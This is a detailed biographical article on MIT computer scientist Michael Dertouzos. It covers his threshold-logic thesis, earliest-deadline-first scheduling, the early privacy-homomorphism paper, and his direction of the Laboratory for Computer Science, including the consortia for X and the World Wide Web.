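# Michael Dertouzos: from Athens to director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science

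## From Athens to the MIT faculty, 1936–1974

Michael Leonidas Dertouzos (5 November 1936 – 27 August 2001) was a Greek-born engineer and computer scientist. He spent his whole academic career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and directed its Laboratory for Computer Science (LCS) from 1974 until he died. He is known mostly for his work in those later years, when he helped bring the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, to MIT and wrote for the general public about networks and computers that ordinary people could use. In the less familiar first half of his career, he worked on measuring devices for a piano company, wrote a doctoral thesis on logic circuits, redesigned an undergraduate course and chaired a company that made display terminals.

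Most of the dates for that first half come from his own curriculum vitae of about 1993, *Michael L. Dertouzos Extended Biography*, and from a memorial by Victor Zue, who succeeded him as director. The memorial appeared in the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2011) and is also online as *Michael Dertouzos* at MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that LCS became part of in 2003. Other accounts are less reliable, even on his birthday. Zue gives 5 November 1936. The University of Pittsburgh's hall-of-fame page, *Michael L. Dertouzos*, gives 11 May 1936, which looks like the same date with the day and month swapped. The bookseller Everand's author page, *Michael L Dertouzos*, gives 1937. Zue's date fits the age at death that he and the university both give, sixty-four, while the May date would make it sixty-five.

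### Athens, Arkansas and a piano company

His father was an admiral in the Greek navy and his mother a concert pianist. He turned five in the first autumn of the Axis occupation, and MIT News' obituary, *MIT colleagues attend Dertouzos funeral in Greece*, reports that his earliest memories were of people starving in the streets of Athens. As a boy he often went aboard destroyers and submarines with his father, and he picked up Morse code and some knowledge of ships' machinery. At sixteen he came across the work of Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory.

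He graduated in 1954 from Athens College, a private school where he was later a trustee for many years. As a teenager he wanted to go to MIT, but he went to the University of Arkansas on a Fulbright scholarship. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering there in 1957 and a master's in 1959.

Dertouzos's CV lists him as head of research and development at Baldwin Electronics from 1958 to 1961, so he started at twenty-one or twenty-two, before finishing his master's degree. According to MIT News, the employer was Baldwin Piano, where he worked on shaft-angle encoders, and he also sold soft drinks for a time. A shaft-angle encoder measures how far an axle has turned and reports it in a form that a digital circuit can use. In the optical version, a lamp shines through a disk with alternating clear and opaque segments onto a light sensor. As the disk turns, the light flickers, and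 a circuit counts the flickers. An incremental encoder only counts movement from a starting point and cannot read the absolute position. The lowest-numbered of Dertouzos's four US patents, 3,058,001, covers an incremental photoelectric encoder, which fits the Baldwin work closely.

### The doctorate and the academic ranks

Dertouzos came to MIT in 1961 as a research assistant and finished his doctorate in electrical engineering in 1964, with a thesis on designing circuits from threshold elements, components whose output depends on whether a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. He joined the faculty the same year as an assistant professor and held a Ford postdoctoral fellowship there until 1966. He became an associate professor in 1968 and a full professor in 1973.

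Dertouzos joined the MIT faculty in 1964, the date given by his CV, Zue and the university's obituary. Some popular accounts wrongly give 1968, including *A tribute to his contributions by Google*, which reprints the text that accompanied a Google Doodle on his birthday. The later date probably comes from confusion with his promotion to associate professor.

Dertouzos moved gradually from using computers to study circuits to studying computers themselves. Zue places his switch from electrical engineering to computer science in the early 1970s, but the list of papers and student theses in the *Extended Biography* suggests that it began almost as soon as he had his degree. In December 1965 he and his students were already issuing reports on programs for "on-line" circuit design, in which an engineer sat at a terminal, described a circuit and got the computer's analysis back while still thinking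 about the problem. Most of his listed papers from the rest of the decade are about such programs and the graphics they needed. The doctoral theses he supervised also shifted from circuits to computing. C. W. Therrien's, in 1969, was about "tearing" electrical networks, or cutting a large circuit into pieces for analysis. In September 1974 Gregory Pfister finished one on the computer control of changing pictures, and Stephen Ward finished one on programming languages.

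### A first course that joined circuits to computation

Dertouzos's teaching shifted in the same way. Between 1966 and 1971 he developed a new MIT subject, 6.001, titled "Networks, Systems and Computation". It covered both continuous and discrete signals, both linear and nonlinear circuits, and solution both by formula and by algorithm.

A small example (not taken from the course itself) shows why these belong together. A capacitor that discharges through a resistor loses voltage at a rate proportional to the voltage left, and calculus gives the answer as a formula, v(t) = v(0)·e^(−t/RC), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. A computer can get nearly the same answer with no calculus by moving forward in small time steps h and applying one rule over and over:

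v(t + h) ≈ v(t) · (1 − h/RC)

The rule is itself a discrete system, so a student who works through it has met both kinds of system. If the resistor is replaced by a component whose current follows a nonlinear curve, there is usually no simple formula, but the step-by-step rule needs only one term changed. An engineer trained only on formulas would be limited to the circuits that formulas can handle.

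Dertouzos taught the material to teachers from other universities in a summer course at Princeton in 1968, and in 1971 he reported on it in an education journal as a five-year experiment. He then wrote the textbook, *Systems, Networks, and Computation*, with Michael Athans, Richard Spann and Samuel Mason. The first volume, *Basic Concepts*, came out in 1972 and the second, *Multivariable Methods*, in 1974, though Zue dates the whole work to 1972.

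His later courses dealt less with circuits. He developed 6.031, "Structure and Interpretation of Computer Languages", which became part of MIT's core curriculum. In the summer of 1972, he and Ward built a system for the course that let students share one PDP-11/45 minicomputer. Another new subject, 6.175, was a robotics laboratory that combined microcomputers with control engineering.

### Honors

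The textbook won him the Terman Award, one of two prizes he received for early work. His other honors came after he became director.

| Year | Honor |
|---|---|
| 1968 | B. J. Thompson Prize of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), for the best paper by an author under thirty |
| 1975 | Terman Award of the American Society for Engineering Education, for the best engineering educator under forty |
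| 1976 | Fellow of the IEEE |
| 1980 | Member of the Academy of Athens |
| 1990 | Member of the US National Academy of Engineering |
| 2000 | Honorary doctorate, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki |
| No date found | Honorary doctorate, National Technical University, Greece |

Sources disagree about the honorary degrees. Zue names the two universities in the table. The first is certain, because Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's own list, *Michael L. Dertouzos*, records the degree under 20 November 2000. Zue is the only source for the second, but he was a close colleague writing for a formal record. Everand replaces both with a degree from the University of Athens. Dertouzos's name is missing from that university's *ΕΠΙΤΙΜΟΙ ΔΙΔΑΚΤΟΡΕΣ*, the School of Science's list of its honorary doctors from 1912 to 2009. Another faculty there could have given him a degree, but Everand's page also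 gets his birth year wrong, so it is weak evidence. His CV of about 1993 lists no honorary degrees, which suggests that he received them all later.

### Time-sharing, ARPA and Project MAC

The laboratory that Dertouzos later directed grew out of the inconvenience of using MIT's computers in the 1950s. A large computer was far too expensive for one person or research group (an IBM 709 cost about $3 million), so MIT ran its machines by *batch processing*. Programmers handed punched cards to an operator, who collected everyone's jobs on a tape and ran them one after another. The programmers came back later for their results, and a single typing mistake could waste a day. Jerome Saltzer, who had used the system, told Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001) in an interview for *A Marriage of Convenience* that research on artificial intelligence needed a dozen exchanges with the machine an hour, not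 one a day.

John McCarthy, then a young MIT professor, proposed *time-sharing* in a memo of January 1959. A person at a keyboard spends most of the time reading and thinking, so the computer can serve other people in the meantime. If it switches among users fast enough, each seems to have a private machine. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT demonstrated a working version, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), in November 1961, with four users at once.

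In CTSS a hardware timer interrupted whatever program was running. A supervisor program then moved that user's work out of memory, brought in the next user's and restarted the timer. Deciding whose turn came next was difficult because the system could not know beforehand which jobs would be short. Corbató's group used a series of queues. A new job joined the first queue and got roughly one second. If it needed more, it dropped to the second queue, where it waited until the first was empty and then got two seconds. The allowance doubled with each further drop. Short jobs therefore finished quickly, and long calculations ran when the system would otherwise have been idle. Users soon discovered that they could return a long job to the first queue by stopping and restarting it.

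CTSS was an experiment, and MIT did not have the money to build something larger. The money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The US Defense Department had created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, to pay for research beyond the immediate needs of the armed services. According to Chiou and colleagues, other funders supported university research with tens of thousands of dollars, while ARPA was willing to spend millions. From 1962, J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had become convinced that people and computers should work together interactively, ran its computing office.

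*Project MAC*, a history by a former staff member (Van Vleck, 2025), traces the project to a train journey in November 1962. Licklider was returning to Washington from a meeting in Virginia with Robert Fano, an MIT professor of electrical engineering, and suggested that Fano bring together MIT's scattered computer researchers. Fano wrote the proposal before New Year's Day, and Project MAC began on 1 July 1963 with about $2.2 million for its first year. The initials stood for Multiple-Access Computer to the systems builders and Machine-Aided Cognition to the AI researchers. Fano called it a project and not a laboratory so that people could join without leaving their own laboratories. He also had to defend computer science as a subject, and recalled that Jerome Wiesner, a future president of MIT, fell asleep while Fano was explaining to him what it was.

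About a third of the resources went to time-sharing systems, mainly Multics, a more ambitious successor to CTSS that took about twice as long and cost about twice as much as planned. Another third went to the AI group under Marvin Minsky, and the rest supported computing in other fields. The AI group never fitted in well. Corbató's side wanted a dependable service for as many people as possible, while Minsky's wanted powerful machines for a few expert programmers, who disliked the restrictions that a public service needs. The group had its own computers and wrote its own operating system, pointedly named the Incompatible Timesharing System. Fano recalled that it also had a separate ARPA contract. It left in 1970 to form the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Chiou and colleagues found no single quarrel behind the split and concluded that it formalized a separation that had existed for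 years. MIT's best-known AI researchers were therefore outside the organization when Dertouzos took it over in 1974.

### Computek and the appointment as director

Time-sharing also created a market for terminals, since every user of a shared computer needed one. Many of MIT's users had only Teletypes or electric typewriters, which could print text but were of little use for drawing a circuit. Dertouzos had been working on low-cost graphics for his design programs, and in 1968 he co-founded Computek to make and sell a graphical display terminal based on one of his patents. MIT CSAIL ranks the terminal among the earliest of its kind. Zue credits him alone with founding the company, but in his CV Dertouzos called himself one of three founders. The other two were Marvin C. Lewis and Huber Graham. Graham is probably the H. L. Graham who wrote a master's thesis on graphical displays under Dertouzos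 and published a paper on the subject with him in 1966.

He chaired Computek's board, from the start by his own account, and stayed an MIT professor throughout. In the early 1970s the company brought out "intelligent" terminals, which have some computing power of their own and so do not have to send every small operation to the central machine. Both Zue and Everand call these the first of their kind, but neither source is disinterested (one is a memorial, the other an author's publicity biography), so it is safer to say that Computek was early. Dertouzos's two remaining patents, for a thermal printer and a graphic tablet on which a user draws by hand, are also for equipment that connects people to computers.

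Dertouzos joined Project MAC in the early 1970s, when it was past its peak. By Van Vleck's figures, which he warns are rough, its staff fell from 475 in 1965–66 to 275 in 1973–74, and its budget fell from $4.3 million in 1969–70 to about $3 million. Besides losing the AI group, the project was handing Multics over to the computer manufacturer Honeywell, which announced it as a commercial product in 1973. Fano had given up the directorship in 1967, and Licklider and then Edward Fredkin had followed him. In 1974 Dertouzos became the fourth director, at thirty-seven. He sold Computek when he took the post, and a year later he renamed Project MAC the Laboratory for Computer Science.

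## Threshold logic and other technical work

Dertouzos's 1964 thesis, "Threshold-Element Synthesis", examined what a single electronic component can compute and how a designer should set it. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Michael Leonidas Dertouzos* lists Alfred Kriss Susskind as his adviser. Dertouzos published the main results in a journal that October. In 1965 he turned the thesis into a 256-page monograph, *Threshold logic*, which came out in Russian in 1966.

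### Threshold functions

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives an output of 0 or 1. An ordinary logic gate computes a very simple one, such as "and" or "or", and a designer wires many gates together to get anything more complicated. A threshold element does more at once, because it compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold T:

f(x1, …, xn) = 1 if w1x1 + … + wnxn ≥ T, and 0 otherwise

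A Boolean function that one such element can compute is a *threshold function*. For example, "x1 and (x2 or x3)" needs two ordinary gates, but a single threshold element with weights 2, 1, 1 and threshold 3 can compute it, because the total reaches 3 only if x1 contributes 2 and at least one of the others contributes 1.

Geometrically, the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube, and the plane 2x1 + x2 + x3 = 2.5 separates the three corners with output 1 from the five with output 0. Threshold functions are also called *linearly separable* because they allow such a separation.

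Exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, does not allow one. Its weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- 0 < T, since inputs 0, 0 give 0
- w1 ≥ T, since inputs 1, 0 give 1
- w2 ≥ T, since inputs 0, 1 give 1
- w1 + w2 < T, since inputs 1, 1 give 0

Adding the two "≥" lines gives w1 + w2 ≥ 2T, and adding the two "<" lines gives w1 + w2 < 2T, so no weights can satisfy all four lines. Exclusive-or and its negation are the only functions of two inputs, out of 16, that are not threshold functions. The proportion of threshold functions falls fast as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 with three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 with four.

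### The characteristic vector

Writing out the inequalities is easy for two inputs, but the number of inequalities doubles with each added input. For a function of n inputs, Dertouzos worked instead with n + 1 numbers, called the *characteristic vector*. The calculation uses +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0 for inputs and outputs. The first number, b0, is the sum of the output, f(x), over all possible combinations of inputs. Each of the others, bi, is the sum of f(x)·xi, which is the number of times the output agrees with input i minus the number of times it disagrees.

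For "x1 and (x2 or x3)" the output is +1 three times and −1 five times, so b0 is −2. It agrees with x1 in seven cases out of eight, which gives 6, and with x2 and x3 in five cases each, which gives 2 and 2. The vector is (−2; 6, 2, 2). (Many authors divide everything by the number of inputs, here eight.)

The vector discards most of the information about a function. Exclusive-or agrees with each of its inputs exactly half the time, so its vector is (0; 0, 0), the same as its negation's. But C. K. Chow had proved in 1961 that no other Boolean function has the same vector as a threshold function, and most researchers now call the numbers in the vector Chow parameters. The theorem gives a second proof that exclusive-or is not a threshold function. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants the weights, because Chow's proof gives no hint of how to find them, as De, Diakonikolas and colleagues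 (2012) point out in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*.

In *An Approach to Single-Threshold-Element Synthesis*, Dertouzos (1964) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for a function to be realizable by a single threshold element, recast the search for weights as a minimization, and drew up a lookup table for functions of up to six variables.

A short derivation in modern notation shows how the vector can lead to the weights. Let L(x) = w1x1 + … + wnxn − T, the amount by which the weighted sum exceeds the threshold. Multiplying L(x) by f(x) and adding over all inputs gives

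Σ f(x)L(x) = w1b1 + … + wnbn − T·b0

so the total depends on f only through its vector. It can never be more than Σ|L(x)|, and it equals Σ|L(x)| only when f(x) and L(x) have the same sign everywhere, provided L(x) is never zero. In that case the weights realize f. Chow's theorem follows at once: any other function with the same vector would reach the same maximum with the same weights, so it would have the same signs and be the same function.

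The difference between the two sides then measures how wrong a set of weights is, and the designer must reduce it to zero. In the example, weights 2, 1, 1 with threshold 1 (the right threshold once the inputs are ±1) give 18 on both sides. Weights 1, 1, 1 with threshold 0, a simple majority vote, give 12 against 10. The difference of 2 comes from the one input that the majority vote gets wrong, x1 = −1 with x2 = x3 = +1. The measure is also convex, so a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Dertouzos and Z. C. Fluhr published "Minimization and Convexity in Threshold Logic" in 1967.

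Absolute values are awkward to minimize, so one can approximate |L(x)| with a multiple of L(x)². The minimum then falls at weights proportional to the vector itself. For the example, this gives weights of 6, 2 and 2, which work once the accompanying threshold is raised from 2 to about 4. In Dertouzos's method, too, a rough approximation ties the weights directly to the vector, while a closer one gives exact weights but requires more computation.

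The table made the computation unnecessary for small functions. There are about 15 million threshold functions of six variables, too many to print. But negating an input only changes the sign of its entry in the vector, and swapping two inputs only swaps their entries. Dertouzos therefore tabulated absolute values, so that one row could cover all the functions related by these changes. For instance, "not x1 and (x2 or x3)" has the vector (−2; −6, 2, 2) and the weights −2, 1, 1. A designer worked out the vector, looked up its absolute values, and either read off the weights or learned that there were none.

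### Voters, neurons and new circuits

The method had no guarantee of speed beyond six variables. De and colleagues list the 1965 book's method among several heuristics of the period, which others later compared by experiment. Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio published the first provably efficient algorithm in 2011. It takes approximate Chow parameters and returns weights that give the right output on all but a small fraction ε of input combinations. Its running time was polynomial in the number of variables, n, but doubly exponential in 1/ε². De and colleagues reduced it to roughly n² · (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)), which grows much more slowly as ε shrinks.

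In *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2018) extended the approach to functions whose weighted sums may include products of inputs. Exclusive-or is one of these functions, since with ±1 values it equals −x1x2. The extended vector of Chow parameters has an entry for that product, which is −4 for exclusive-or and +4 for its negation, so the two functions no longer have the same vector.

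Voting theorists rediscovered Chow's theorem in the 1970s, because a weighted vote is a threshold function and bᵢ measures voter i's influence. In the example, the first voter has twice as many votes as each of the others but three times the influence (6 versus 2).

A threshold element is also the simplest model of a neuron. Frank Rosenblatt based his 1958 perceptron on it, and the publisher's synopsis of *Threshold Logic* lists bionics among the fields in which the book might be of interest. Dertouzos dealt with how a designer can find the weights when the output for every input is known in advance, whereas a perceptron starts with arbitrary weights and corrects them using examples. No choice of weights lets a single element compute exclusive-or, but a two-layer network can compute it.

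Engineers still design circuits from threshold elements, partly because some new kinds of hardware suit them. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Advancing LUT-based Threshold Logic Synthesis with Enhanced Area Estimation*, estimate an element's area by adding the sizes of its weights and threshold, so an element with weights 2, 1, 1 and threshold 3 has an area of 7. To save time, an earlier design program stored one area for all functions that differ only in negated inputs, much as Dertouzos's table grouped them. This grouping works for finding weights but is misleading for area, since two functions in the same group as the example have areas of 4 and 5. Estimating area separately for such functions reduced the area of test circuits by 6.12% to 6.54% on average. The program finds weights by solving inequalities rather than from the characteristic vector, the method in Dertouzos's thesis.

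### Earliest-deadline-first scheduling

From 1965 to 1972, Dertouzos and his students published work on Circal, one of their on-line circuit-design programs. His next lasting result concerned computers that control machinery, where even a correct answer can wreck a plant if it arrives late.

In August 1974, at a congress in Stockholm, he presented the paper "Control Robotics: The Procedural Control of Physical Processes". As Mok (1983) describes the scheme in *Fundamental Design Problems of Distributed Systems for the Hard-Real-Time Environment*, the control software consists of small programs called daemons, each waiting for some condition to become true. The system has to notice the condition within a set time, and the daemon then has to finish its work by a deadline. Under the *earliest-deadline-first* (EDF) rule, the processor always runs the ready daemon whose deadline comes soonest,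 interrupting another if necessary.

Dertouzos proved that earliest-deadline-first (EDF) scheduling is optimal on one processor, meaning that if any schedule meets every deadline, EDF does too. Mok calls the technique "time slice swapping". The proof starts with a schedule that meets every deadline and finds the first moment when that schedule departs from EDF by running task A while task B, with an earlier deadline, is waiting. B must run at some later moment before its own deadline, so the two slices can be swapped. B then runs sooner, and A's slice moves later but still falls before B's deadline, which is earlier than A's. Every deadline still holds, and repeating the swap turns the whole schedule into EDF. EDF requires no knowledge of which tasks will arrive in the future.

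Liu and Layland had already studied EDF in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), under the name "deadline driven scheduling"; Liu was at Project MAC. They considered only tasks that repeat at fixed intervals, each due before its next request. Their test for such tasks is to divide each one's running time by its interval and add up the results; EDF meets every deadline if and only if the total is at most 1. Dertouzos's proof provides no such test, but it doesn't require fixed intervals, which Liu and Layland counted among their least defensible assumptions, and it covers tasks that arrive at any time.

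Suppose task A needs 2 units of time every 5 and task B needs 4 units every 7. Together they need 2/5 + 4/7 = 34/35 of the processor's time, so EDF should just meet every deadline. It runs A until time 2 and then starts B. When A's second request arrives at time 5, B has one unit left and is due at 7, while A is not due until 10, so EDF finishes B at time 6 and then returns to A. If the processor always put the more frequent task first, it would switch to A at time 5 and run it until 7, and B would miss its deadline with one unit left. If it always put B first, A would miss its deadline at time 5. Liu and Layland showed that with fixed priorities, two tasks are only certain to meet their deadlines if they use no more than about 83% of the processor's time, and that this limit drops toward 69% as the number of tasks grows.

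EDF is optimal only if any task can be interrupted, and only on a single processor. For example, two processors might be given three jobs, two that need 1 unit of time each by time 2 and one that needs 3 units by time 3. EDF starts the two short jobs together, so the long one cannot finish before time 4. Starting the long job immediately and running the short ones in turn on the other processor would meet all three deadlines.

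Dertouzos and Aloysius Mok, a student at the laboratory, proved a stronger result: on several processors, no scheduling rule can be optimal without advance knowledge of arrivals, even if jobs can be interrupted freely. Suppose two processors receive jobs P and Q, each needing 2 units by time 4, and job R, needing 4 units by time 8. If R gets any time before time 2, two more jobs may arrive at time 2 that each need 2 units by time 4, and the processors cannot finish everything due by then. If R gets no time before time 2, two jobs may arrive at time 4 that each need 4 units by time 8, and the processors cannot finish both of them and R. With advance knowledge of the arrivals, all deadlines could be met in either case. Two different deadlines are therefore enough to rule out an optimal rule, and Hong and Leung (1992) proved in *On-Line Scheduling of Real-Time Tasks* that such a rule does exist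 when all jobs share one deadline.

The result first appeared in Mok (1976), *Task Scheduling in the Control Robotics Environment*, a memo that Dertouzos supervised. The two men presented a joint paper at a conference in Texas in October 1978. Dertouzos's *Extended Biography* lists a paper of the same title in a software engineering journal in May 1979, but the journal version on record, Dertouzos and Mok's *Multiprocessor on-line scheduling of hard-real-time tasks*, is in volume 15, number 12 (December 1989). The journal version adds conditions under which a set of tasks can still be scheduled optimally as it runs.

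### Computing on encrypted data

Dertouzos's most influential paper may be *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978), an eleven-page paper he wrote with Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two cryptographers at his laboratory. They presented it at a conference in Atlanta in October 1977, just after Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir had invented the RSA cipher. The paper describes a hypothetical small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer but does not trust the people who run it. Encrypting the records would protect them, but the computer could then only store them. To find the average loan, the company would have to retrieve all the records and decrypt them at its own office.

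The paper proposed a *privacy homomorphism*, an encryption that lets the computer work on the encrypted records directly. Each operation on the real data, such as addition, needs a matching operation on the encrypted data that yields the encrypted answer. RSA already has this property for multiplication, because it encrypts a number x as x^e modulo n, and x^e times y^e is (xy)^e. With the toy values n = 33 and e = 3, the number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 64, or 31 modulo 33. The computer multiplies 8 by 31 and gets 248, which is 17 modulo 33. The real product, 8, encrypts to 512, which is also 17 modulo 33, so the computer has multiplied 2 by 4 without having access to either number or the answer.

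Averaging loans also requires addition, though, and Rivest and colleagues offered four other sample schemes that could add. They also proved that no scheme can be secure if the computer can encrypt numbers of its choice and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger. It could then compare a secret loan with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and close in on the exact amount. This ruled out one of the paper's own examples of a useful question, how many loans were over $5,000.

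All four additive schemes were broken. In *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, Brickell and Yacobi (1988) used encrypted data alone to break the scheme that hid numbers in exponents and the one that turned each number into values of a polynomial at secret points. An attacker who knew a few of the original numbers could break the other two, which used remainders and a secret number base respectively. The remainder scheme, for example, replaces a number with its remainders after division by two secret primes. If an attacker knows that 50 has the first remainder 1 and 30 has the first remainder 2, the first prime must divide both 49 and 28, so it is 7. The RSA scheme remained as secure as RSA itself, although someone who knows n and e can encrypt every plausible loan amount and look for a match.

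Rivest had anticipated this. In the discussion printed with the paper, Michael Rabin pointed out that a bank's customer knows his own deposits and could use them to attack the system. Rivest agreed that all the schemes were vulnerable to such attacks and said, "I do not consider any of them very satisfactory".

The question stayed open until 2009, when Craig Gentry, a doctoral student at Stanford, constructed the first plausible *fully* homomorphic scheme, which allows any number of additions and multiplications and therefore any computation. His encrypted values contain a little random noise, which grows with each operation and would eventually make them unreadable. Before that happens, the computer runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted value using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces the same value, still encrypted, with less noise. Gentry's approach also avoids the limit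 on comparisons, because the outcome of a comparison stays encrypted too. The loan company could therefore get a count of its loans over $5,000 that only it could read.

By 2026 people use homomorphic encryption without noticing it, but only for narrow jobs. Since 2024, for example, iPhones have been able to look up an unknown caller's number on a server without revealing the number to the server. General computing on encrypted data is still often thousands of times slower than ordinary computing, and several companies are developing special chips to speed it up.

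## Directing the laboratory and advising governments and industry

After he became director in 1974, Dertouzos wrote fewer technical papers and worked mostly to support other people's research. The professors ran their own groups, and his job was to keep the sponsors paying, favor some research directions over others and persuade companies to take part.

Dertouzos renamed Project MAC a year later to emphasize that its research was long-term, Zue explains. The word "project" had helped Fano to recruit, but it implied that the work would end.

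Sources disagree about how large LCS became. The categories in *Laboratory for Computer Science Progress Report 21* (1984) add up to 340 people, and *Laboratory for Computer Science Progress Report 23* gives 331 for 1985–86. Dertouzos put the number at "some 500" in his *Extended Biography* of about 1993, while MIT News gave 400 when he died. The figures differ partly because they include different groups. The MIT News figure covers faculty, graduate students and research staff, but the 1985–86 total also includes 90 undergraduates. Without them, LCS had 241 people that year, so it grew a good deal in Dertouzos's last fifteen years.

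### Sponsors and directions

DARPA supplied more than half of the laboratory's research funds in both 1983–84 and 1985–86. The rest came from 15 other sponsors in the first of those years and 11 in the second. According to the Computing Research Association, DARPA's computing office chose programs that would remove bottlenecks in military command and control. The agency's support could also weaken. George Heilmeier became DARPA's director the year after Dertouzos took over the laboratory, and Norberg's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) covers Heilmeier's attempts in the mid-1970s to cut research on artificial intelligence.

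Corbató, who had worked with such sponsors since the 1960s, thought Dertouzos was unusually good with them. He told MIT News that Dertouzos could draw the best research ideas out of the laboratory and teach officials without talking down to them. Dertouzos was also formally responsible for the results. The MIT Laboratory for Computer Science's *Progress Report 20* names him as principal investigator on the DARPA contract that ran from January 1983 to December 1985.

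In October 1983 Dertouzos, the computer architect Arvind and Robert Iannucci described a "multiprocessor emulation facility", a set of linked computers that would imitate a much larger parallel machine. Arvind's group wanted to build a *dataflow* computer, which carries out each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready instead of following a fixed order. The emulator would let the group test the design before paying for custom chips. DARPA funded the facility through its new Strategic Computing Program, and IBM sent three engineers to help. The plan was for 64 large computers. By mid-1986 the facility was running with 38, and the first tests had already led the group to revise its design.

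The laboratory divided its work into four areas: knowledge-based programs, such as aids to medical diagnosis; machines, languages and systems; theory; and "computers and people". The largest area, machines, languages and systems, included distributed computing, in which many separate machines share a job. Zue calls distributed computing a passion of Dertouzos's from the 1970s on. In January 1986 LCS began a "Common System" that would let a program on one kind of computer use part of a program written in a different language on another kind.

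Dertouzos also let his researchers do business. Garfinkel (1999), in *Fountain of Ideas*, describes a string of companies that LCS people started while keeping their MIT connections, and Dertouzos told him that he had enjoyed "two lives" himself, going to Computek when the laboratory bored him and back again when the engineering did. (Garfinkel dates the sale of Computek to 1977. Dertouzos's CV ends his chairmanship in 1974, and Garfinkel's chronology is unreliable elsewhere: he makes Licklider director of the laboratory after the failure of a company founded in 1979.)

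Some of LCS's dealings with industry resembled barter. LCS had developed the NuBus, a standard set of connections through which a computer's processor, memory and add-on cards exchange data. The laboratory passed the design to Texas Instruments in exchange for 30 computers, which it used for research on distributed systems.

### Competitors on neutral ground

Dertouzos's most distinctive contribution as an organizer was the *neutral consortium*, in which competing companies agree on a technical standard at a university, which has no products to sell. If ten manufacturers each have their own way of putting windows on a screen, programmers must write 500 versions to make 50 programs run on all ten machines. If the manufacturers share one standard, they write ten implementations of it and the programmers write 50 programs, for a total of 60 pieces of work.

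Every manufacturer gains from a common standard, but each would prefer the standard to be its own design, because it would start ahead and could later change the rules to suit its products. Its rivals know this and hold back. A university has no product to favor, so a company that joins risks less.

LCS had helped companies agree on a standard before it had a consortium of its own. Robert Metcalfe, who had built network hardware at Project MAC, invented the Ethernet local network at Xerox in 1973. In 1979 he returned to LCS as a consultant at Dertouzos's invitation, and from there he enlisted Digital Equipment, Intel and Xerox to make Ethernet a public standard. Xerox eventually licensed its patents for $1,000 per company. Garfinkel doubts that Metcalfe could have recruited those firms without an impartial institution behind him.

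Robert Scheifler of LCS and Jim Gettys, an engineer from Digital Equipment, did much of the early work on the X Window System, starting in 1984. A program that uses X sends its drawing commands over a network to the user's screen, so the program and the screen can belong to computers of different makes. MIT gave the code away on terms that let companies build it into products they sold. As manufacturers adopted X, they needed someone to keep their versions compatible, and in 1988 Dertouzos formed the X Consortium at MIT, with Scheifler as its director.

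In the same year Dertouzos joined the organizing committee of the Open Software Foundation, which IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others set up to produce a common version of the Unix operating system. AT&T and Sun Microsystems backed a rival body, and the two camps had a commercial dispute over Unix that lasted for years, though both used the X Window System.

The World Wide Web needed the same kind of arrangement by 1994. Tim Berners-Lee had invented it at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and companies were starting to sell browsers. If each company added its own features, pages written for one browser would fail in another. Berners-Lee moved to LCS, and W3C began work there in October 1994. The French research institute INRIA became its European host in 1995, and Keio University in Japan became its Asian host in 1996. In his memoir *Weaving the Web* (1999),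 Berners-Lee gives the original fees as $50,000 a year for full members and $5,000 for smaller ones.

Zue credits Dertouzos with conceiving the consortium and persuading Berners-Lee to lead it. In his own tribute in MIT News, Berners-Lee doubted that W3C would have existed without Dertouzos, but described him as turning "a half-formed idea" into an international organization, which suggests that the idea did not begin with Dertouzos alone. The Dutch trade paper Computable reported Berners-Lee's story about the early days, when his small group was in danger of drifting. Dertouzos sat the group down for eight hours until its goals and structure were clear, and suddenly the project seemed feasible. Zue remembers that Dertouzos liked to quote Lao-zi on leaders whose subjects hardly notice them, though people at W3C did notice his leadership.

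W3C could recommend a standard but could not make anyone follow it, and in the late 1990s Netscape and Microsoft kept adding features of their own. In 2004 Apple, Mozilla and Opera disagreed with W3C's plans for HTML, the language of web pages, and started a separate group to develop it. W3C gave up control of HTML to that group in 2019, so browser makers again controlled the web's central standard, although W3C still sets many others.

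### Project Athena and Project Oxygen

Dertouzos used the same contacts for education. In 1982 he helped found Project Athena, which was to give MIT students computing across the campus. He suggested the name, recruited industrial partners and sat on the executive committee for several years. Digital Equipment and IBM supplied most of the machines, so the project needed programs that students could use on either company's computers. In September 1983, Dertouzos and Joel Moses, a former associate director of LCS, wrote a paper for the project titled "Coherence". X was developed partly within Athena because of this need for compatibility.

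Harold Abelson, an MIT computer scientist who had written with Dertouzos about educational computing, called Project Athena a direct result of his leadership. But Dertouzos was one of several founders, and others ran the project day to day.

Near the end of his directorship, in 1999, Dertouzos organized Project Oxygen, a joint effort of LCS and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Fixmer, 2001, *Michael Dertouzos, 1936*). The $50 million project aimed to make computers much easier to use, partly through speech. DARPA paid for some of it, and an alliance of companies that included Hewlett-Packard, Nokia, Philips and the Japanese telephone company NTT paid for the rest. Dertouzos died before it had produced much, but it put the two laboratories to work on one program, three decades after Minsky's group had left Project MAC. The laboratories merged in 2003.

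### Who invented the "LCS inventions"?

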